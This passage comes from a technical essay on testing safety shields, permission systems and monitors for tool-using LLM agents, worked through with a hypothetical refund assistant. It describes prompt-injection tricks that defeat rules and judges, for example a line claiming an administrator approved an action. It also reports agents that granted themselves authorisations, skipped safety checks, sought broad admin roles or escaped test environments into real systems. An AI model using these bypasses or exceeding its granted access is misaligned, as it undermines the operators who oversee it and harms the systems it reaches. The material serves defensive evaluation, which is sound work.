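The assessor then tries to make each assumption fail. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found two such failures in their own simulation of an agent that plans medical evacuations. Their rules restricted where casualty records could go, but the tools for creating, copying and summarising records could each put one in a forbidden place without going through the check. The agent could also issue itself the authorisation that a rule required. They closed the first gap and added a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every tool that can place one. They closed the second by accepting authorisations only from someone other than the agent.

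An equivalent test for refunds would be to attempt a refund over the limit in a copy of the billing system, using each tool, script and password that can pay a customer.

For each component of the trusted base, the assessor then records who can change it, which version the assessor examined, and which assumption would fail if the component were faulty. If an outside company can change a component without notice, as with a remote payment service, the assessor has to repeat the test regularly.

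### Recording the cost

Four measurements cover most of what the company gives up:

| Measure | What to record | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Needed tasks still possible | The share of past tickets that someone could finish with the agent's tools | Choosing only tickets that the tools were designed for |
| Good actions blocked | Refused calls that a reviewer considers correct, and tasks that fail because of them | Counting refusals without checking whether the agent found another way |
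| Added time and cost | Time, model fees and staff approvals per completed task, with and without the restrictions | Averaging failed runs together with completed ones |
| Authoring effort | Hours spent writing, reviewing and repairing tools, catalog entries and rules | Stopping the count at launch |

For the first measure, a person should work through the tickets using only the agent's tools. This separates tasks that the tools make impossible from tasks that the agent merely gets wrong. For the second measure, the assessor should note the reason for each refusal. The shield has to refuse a $200 refund while the automatic refund is still possible, but if a refusal results from an overly broad catalog entry, a narrower entry could prevent it.

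*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) shows how a configuration error can distort cost measurements. The study compared MCP tools with an ordinary command line by running one six-step GitHub task on seven agent harnesses and five models. In one setup, a configuration error made GitHub reject every MCP call, but the run looked like an ordinary partial success. With that run counted as a failure, over 40% of MCP spending appeared to have produced no completed work. After the correction, the figure was 12.9%.

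They avoided other errors by inspecting the repository instead of trusting the agent's report, and by logging which tools the agent called, since agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. They also excluded failed runs from the average token counts. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for a completed one.

There is little evidence on authoring effort. In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues adapted their system to military supply convoys with about forty lines of new content. However, they had designed the convoy scenarios to mirror the evacuation ones, and a line count doesn't show how many hours people spent agreeing on the rules.

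### What AgentDojo and τ²-bench measure

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated settings: banking, Slack messages, travel booking, and an office workspace with email and files. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark records separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attack.

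τ²-bench tests customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a written company policy. The standard tasks contain no planted attacks, so a zero attack rate on them would mean nothing. They can show how much ordinary work a shield prevents. With an added check, as in the tests by Hong and colleagues, they can also show how often an agent breaks the policy.

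A zero attack rate on AgentDojo shows that a defence stopped those attacks on that agent only if the attacks succeed without the defence. When Ray ran a small model on AgentDojo's workspace tasks with no defence, none of 560 attacks succeeded. A gate that refuses every call would also score zero, so a low attack rate is useful evidence only alongside the share of tasks completed.

If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For the 949 attacks in Ray's full test, this limit would be about 0.3%. But AgentDojo reuses the same tasks and goals in many combinations, so its tests aren't independent, and a real attacker can look for a new attack that gets past the defence.

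Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) give an example of what fixed attacks can miss in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote a rule that flags a bank transfer if the payee has never appeared in earlier account data. They then planted a line of text that made the attacker look like a known payee, which defeated the rule in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. The planted line never defeated a stricter version, which accepted a payee only if the name came from the answer to a lookup the agent had made. On AgentDojo's own attacks, the two versions had flagged the same number of runs.

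For a shield with a proof, such a benchmark is mainly useful for testing the proof's assumptions. A successful attack means that an assumption is false, the software has a bug, or the rule doesn't cover the attacker's goal. An attack success rate of zero can't replace the proof, because the proof covers every attack that fits the assumptions, including those that nobody has tried.

The two benchmarks also suit different rules. An AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, so it can't test a rule that requires the user to confirm an action the agent has proposed. In the earlier τ-bench, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. They suggest the field most needs a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

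### Whether narrow tools make agents less capable

Restricting tools can reduce usefulness even if the shield never refuses a call, because an agent may work better with a shell. The evidence is mixed. SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, gave the model special commands for viewing, searching and editing files, and its developers reported better results than with a plain shell. However, mini-SWE-agent, a later related agent, gives the model only a shell.

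Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (2025) is a popular argument for the shell. Vercel's internal agent answered questions by writing database queries. Replacing most of its special tools with a shell raised its success rate from 80% to 100% and cut the average time from 275 to 77 seconds. But the test had only five questions, so the agent succeeded on just one more question than before.

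The post describes the new agent as having a single tool, but its code lists both a sandboxed shell for reading documentation about the data and the database query tool from the old version. Most of the 15 or so tools that Vercel removed helped the agent search that documentation or plan a query, and didn't limit what it could do to the database. Vercel also credits the result to unusually clear documentation.

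In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, a follow-up with Vercel, Goyal (2026) asked agents questions about GitHub issues. In the first run, an agent with SQL answered every question correctly, while one with a shell answered 52.7% correctly. The gap narrowed after the teams fixed a slow shell tool and five faulty questions. An agent with both tools was the most reliable because it checked its SQL results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only SQL. Since SQL and a shell are both open-ended tools, these results support matching the tool to the data but aren't evidence for or against narrow tools.

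Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, provide the most direct comparison. They gave two models the same office tasks with different interfaces. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents consists of work for bankers, consultants and lawyers. These are the average scores, which include partial credit:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
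|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that call typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

The shell was also cheaper than typed tools in every case. With Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, the average cost per task was $1.20 with typed tools and $0.37 with the shell. This is strong evidence that typed tools can make agents much less useful for varied office work.

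How much of that loss a builder must accept depends on its cause. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools of its own, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 for its 174 tasks, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. The shell could also contact the company's services directly, and a builder who wants mediation would have to prevent that. On APEX-Agents, where the shell worked on a shared folder of documents, its advantage was much smaller, at 5 to 7 percentage points. A builder could probably keep much of that advantage by running the shell in a disposable workspace with a typed export tool.

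The refund assistant's job is different because it repeats a few known operations. In the τ²-Bench tests by Odersky and colleagues, agents that wrote programs over typed functions did slightly better than agents that used ordinary tool calls, but the tests didn't include a shell. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where the company can isolate arbitrary code, and programs over typed tools where security rules require a fixed catalog. They measured performance and cost, but not how often each interface led to harm.

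Much of the cost may come from the harness rather than the tools. Alier Forment and colleagues found that, in the GitHub task, MCP runs cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as matching command-line runs. Even when all the harnesses used only the command line, two minimal ones were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five. An assessor should therefore use the same harness when comparing interfaces.

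### Rules that need judgement

To enforce a rule against emailing private data, a person or a language model has to judge each free-text email. If a model does it, the company has to choose the score at which an email is blocked. A low threshold catches more violations but blocks many harmless emails.

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Each judge rated how likely an instruction was to break a policy. Ray used half the instructions to choose a threshold that should miss at most a stated share of violations, then tested it on the other half. At a target of 5%, all 23 judges had to block every instruction.

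This result comes from the small sample and doesn't show that the judges were useless. With *n* known violations and a target miss rate *t*, the method sorts the violations by score and sets the threshold at position (*n* + 1) × *t*, rounded down. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, so a 5% target gives a position below 1, which rounds down to zero. No threshold meets the target with the required confidence, so the method blocks everything. It needs at least 19 violations to set a threshold at that target.

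At a 10% target, the position is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any known violation. With this threshold, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. The judges received only the instructions, without the conversation or tool results, which made the task harder. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters blocked 3% of legitimate actions at the same target, while a smaller one blocked 58%.

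The target also applies to one decision at a time. If an agent attempts ten violations and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the risk for the whole task below 5%, Ray divides the target by the number of steps. For ten steps, the target is 0.5% each, and the method needs at least 199 known violations.

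These calculations rely on future violations resembling the known ones, which an attacker can prevent. Ray added a short sentence claiming that an administrator had approved the action. With a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

The company should therefore leave as little as possible to the judge. The refund assistant could send most emails from a template that accepts only an order handle and an amount, so the judge wouldn't need to check them. For the remaining free-text emails, the company should state the estimated miss rate, the examples behind that estimate, and that the guarantee doesn't cover deliberate attacks on the judge.

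### Why recorded runs can't settle the cost

Checking rules against recorded runs takes little work because nobody has to run an agent. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules this way, which require approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, pays money, sends data out or changes settings. On recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which harm results from a chain of ordinary-looking calls.

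AgentDojo records no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky kind. In the banking tasks, which involve paying people, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to unknown payees, rather than every transfer, reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%.

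An agent might still complete its task in a flagged run if the shield were active, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a log shows the refund assistant paying $200 at noon, a payment the shield would have refused. After a refusal, the assistant might pay $150 and hand the rest to a colleague, or it might repeat the same call until it runs out of time. The log contains neither outcome because the refusal never happened.

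Ray proves that better analysis of the logs can't solve this. He constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate, so their logs and judge scores are the same. After a blocked action, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. A gate that must prevent every violation therefore has to intervene more often in the second system, but this difference appears only when the systems run with the gate.

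Ray therefore ran an agent live on AgentDojo, once without a gate and once with each of two gates:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but it also made the agents much less useful. In the workspace tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate reduced usefulness only a little, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

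In a second run of 389 of these tests, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes the five as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the five may be ordinary variation, because the number of attacks that succeeded without any gate also fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs of the same tests. An assessor should therefore run each condition several times.

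A shield can also interfere more with ordinary work than with attacks. In the evacuation simulation, Kekatos and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to plan missions. The shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless episode and 2.4 per episode with an injected instruction. The agent could sometimes work around a refusal. Each condition had only 12 episodes, so these averages are very uncertain. Six of the 12 injected episodes ended in a violation without the shield and none did with it, though the true rate with the shield could be as high as 24%.

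A larger test of 400 missions used a scripted planner instead of the model. Without the shield, the planner delivered every casualty record but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With the shield, it broke no rules and delivered 85%. The shield therefore reduced total deliveries by 15 percentage points but raised deliveries that kept the rules from 23% to 85%. The 60 missions that failed had no permitted destination within reach, so no shield could have allowed them. A language model might recover from refusals less often than the script, which responded sensibly to every one, for example by trying the next hospital.

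## Keeping access from widening after deployment

A test of an agent's safety and usefulness applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, people keep changing what the agent may do, usually one permission at a time and for a sensible reason. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant about an order from last year, which the assistant has no tool to read. The quickest fix is to give its database account read access to the whole archive. The customer gets an answer, but if nobody removes the access, an attacker can exploit it through a hostile email in a later conversation.

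### Grants broader than the task

Agents take this kind of shortcut too. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked the coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and an automated check stopped it from assigning a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that retried a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and reports that agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the review addresses such actions.

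Temporary grants also tend to stay in place after they're needed. PORTICO's expiring handles prevent this, but an ordinary database permission lasts until someone removes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. The cut suggests that some of them hadn't needed that access.

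A general-purpose tool added for rare cases widens access most. Linux's eBPF came to depend on hundreds of unverified helper functions because its restricted language couldn't do everything programs needed. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain shell commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad, because a Python program can run shell commands. These figures don't show how many of the rules the agents still need.

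### Approving without reading

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before every file change, shell command and network request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. As users saw more prompts, they gave each one less attention. They approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

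The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the result is too poor for a builder to rely on repeated prompts as a safeguard.

One remedy is to ask the user less often. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files in the working folder and connect to approved servers, and asks the user only when a command needs something else. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so the sandbox's limits have to prevent most of the harm.

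The other remedy is an automated check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model evaluates each risky action, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It did less well in an earlier Anthropic test on real work, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and blocking 0.4% of harmless actions. The check is probably better than a tired person, but it can't support a shield's guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

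### Switching the checks off

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Experience seems to make this more common. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do so about twice as often, though Anthropic found that they also interrupt the agent more.

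Users often have few good alternatives. Rashidi cites a review of 290 misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks, which found that people routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

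These figures come from developers using a coding agent, often on their own machines. The refund assistant's customers can't switch off its shield, but the staff who maintain it can, and they have a reason to when blocked tickets pile up.

### Test environments that reached real systems

In 2026, agents at several laboratories reached real systems during security tests, although nobody had decided to grant them that access. In two cases, the laboratory had relied on a false assumption about the boundary.

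The best-known case involved OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test environment gave agents access to an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that this service was a safe exception to the environment's isolation. In much of its other work, the company used monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

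OpenAI has since begun isolating its test environments so that a single compromised service can't open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It now requires monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluation for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. A team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't grasp its significance. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

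Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had led to the false assumption that the partner's test environment had no internet connection, and neither company had noticed that it did. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the earliest incident and for starting the review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

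Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires staff and partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and monitor runs live. Its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment of this severity, so Anthropic has added tests that include a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

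The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI disclosed two more cases the same day (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

A company has to keep track of the permissions it grants and also test, from inside the restricted environment, what the agent can actually reach. A perfect record of approved permissions wouldn't have revealed the open connection at Anthropic's partner, because nobody had approved the connection.

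### A routine for changing access

The company can start with a register that gives every grant an owner and an end date:

| Grant | Owner | Reason | Last used | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200 a day | Head of customer service | Ordinary refunds | Today | March 31 |
| Read last year's orders | Recall manager | Kettle recall | January 12 | January 31 |
| Search customers by name | None | Unknown | Never | Immediately |

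A grant should expire on its end date unless the owner renews it. If renewal is automatic, the date has no effect. The "last used" column helps the company find excess permissions, but before removing an unused grant, the owner should check whether a yearly task needs it.

Before any change goes live, software should compare what the agent can do now with what it could do after the change. A solver can compare the authorization rules, but the comparison also has to cover the tool list, each tool's database rights, the network addresses it can contact and the passwords it can read. A change that only removes permissions can go ahead once the company has checked that the agent can still do the work it's needed for. If a change would let the agent do anything new, the owner has to approve it.

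The comparison should list what each setting allows as well as the setting itself. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact one of the company's own web addresses because the product needed it. Anthropic later learned that this approval covered more functions at the address than it had intended. A comparison of settings alone would show such an approval as one harmless-looking new line. Anthropic now recommends treating approval of an address as approval of every function available there.

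The company also needs to log each blocked request, along with the rule that blocked it, whether a reviewer thinks the request was legitimate, and how staff handled the case. Suppose the log shows nine blocked requests for old orders in a month, all to check whether a warranty was still valid. The builder can add `warranty_end(order)`, which returns a single date, and keep the archive closed.

Someone should occasionally check the reviewers' decisions too. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for faulty training environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

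Finally, the company has to re-check its guarantee whenever its tools change, because a new tool may fall outside an existing boundary. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, restricts only shell commands. Anthropic warns that file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine, so a company that relied on the sandbox would lose its guarantee if it added an MCP server.

A supplier can also change a safeguard. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so a model now reviews actions that a person would previously have approved. Administrators can lock in the old setting in advance. Because remote tools can change without notice, the company should repeat its tests of the refund limit both on a schedule and after known changes.

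Some of this work may require a pause in changes. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including broken tasks, flawed scoring and misconfiguration. The figure therefore isn't a rate of access errors, but it shows how many faults can build up when changes outpace review.

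### Refunds above $200

Supervisors now ask for refunds above the daily limit, such as $350 owed to a customer for a faulty dishwasher. Suppose the log of blocked requests contains 12 such cases among 1,000 refund tickets in a month, none above $500. The company could raise the limit for everyone, add a general payment tool, or add one typed operation that needs a supervisor's approval.

For a customer who has received nothing today and may still get the automatic $50 refund, the options compare like this:

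| Change | Most the assistant can pay without a person | Who can receive it | Resulting daily guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap to $500 | $450 | The customer in the conversation | At most $500 per customer |
| Add `pay(account, amount)` | No fixed limit | Any account | None |
| Add `request_large_refund(order, amount)` | $150 | The customer in the conversation | At most $200, or $500 with a supervisor's approval |

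Raising the cap takes the least work. The builder changes one number, adds the larger amounts to the refund tool and recomputes the shield. But 988 of the 1,000 tickets didn't need a higher cap, and the most that a fraudster could obtain in a day with a persuasive email would rise from $150 to $450.

The general payment tool would handle all 12 cases and similar ones in future, but it would undo most of the earlier work. It accepts an account number instead of an order handle, so injected text could supply an attacker's account. The shield also couldn't keep a daily total for each customer, because the account number wouldn't identify the customer. If the builder added a fixed recipient and a limit to prevent this, the result would be another typed refund tool.

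The typed operation takes more work to build, but it leaves ordinary refunds unchanged:

1. The assistant submits an order handle and an amount from $250 to $500, in steps of $50. This creates a request and moves no money.
2. The broker rejects the request if the amount is more than the customer paid for the order.
3. A supervisor sees the complaint, the order, the amount and the customer's refunds for the day, and decides in a system that the assistant can't operate.
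4. If the supervisor approves, the billing system checks the $500 limit again and pays that amount for that order once. The approval expires at midnight.

For the dishwasher, the check counts $350 plus the $50 automatic refund that may still come, and the total of $400 is within the limit. The assistant then can't use the ordinary refund tool for that customer until the next day, because the total is already above $200.

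The builder also has to record in the shield's state whether a customer has received an approved large refund that day. Otherwise, the shield would treat the $350 payment as an error. The trusted base now includes the approval system, and the company also relies on the supervisor's judgement for these refunds.

Twelve approvals a month are unlikely to cause the fatigue that coding agents' prompts cause. The company can test this by occasionally submitting a plainly unjustified request that can't pay out. If supervisors approve it, the approval step isn't working.

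### When wider access is justified

Refusing all three changes would nominally preserve the guarantee, but the customer would still be owed $350. A supervisor might pay manually from another account, or have the assistant spread the refund over several days. If staff don't enter the manual payment in the billing records, the shield's total will be wrong and the assistant may pay the customer again.

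A slightly weaker boundary can prevent more harm than a strict one that people often switch off. Suppose a strict boundary stops every harmful action of a given kind, but people switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If harmful attempts are equally common in all sessions, it stops 75% of them. A looser boundary that always stays on and stops 90% of attempts would prevent more harm.

Anthropic makes a broader case for widening access. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and the company says this has made its developers more productive. It argues that the disadvantages of not using capable agents keep growing, so engineers should focus on limiting the damage an agent could do.

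Anthropic, which sells these agents, reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This is limited evidence of a productivity gain, because those customers chose to adopt auto mode and may differ from others in many ways. The argument is strongest where the company can still state the worst outcome after the change.

The first version of Claude Cowork, for example, ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. The agent couldn't respond if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the program that runs the agent outside. The code that the agent writes still runs inside, and Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them need to work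 with other programs on the user's computer. This is a larger concession, because the virtual machine no longer isolates those servers and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

The refund company may also need to widen access later. If large refunds rose to 200 a month and supervisors approved nearly all of them after careful checks, the approval step would add delay but little protection. The company could then let the assistant refund up to $300 a day for a few products whose faults are easy to confirm, and keep the approval step for everything else.
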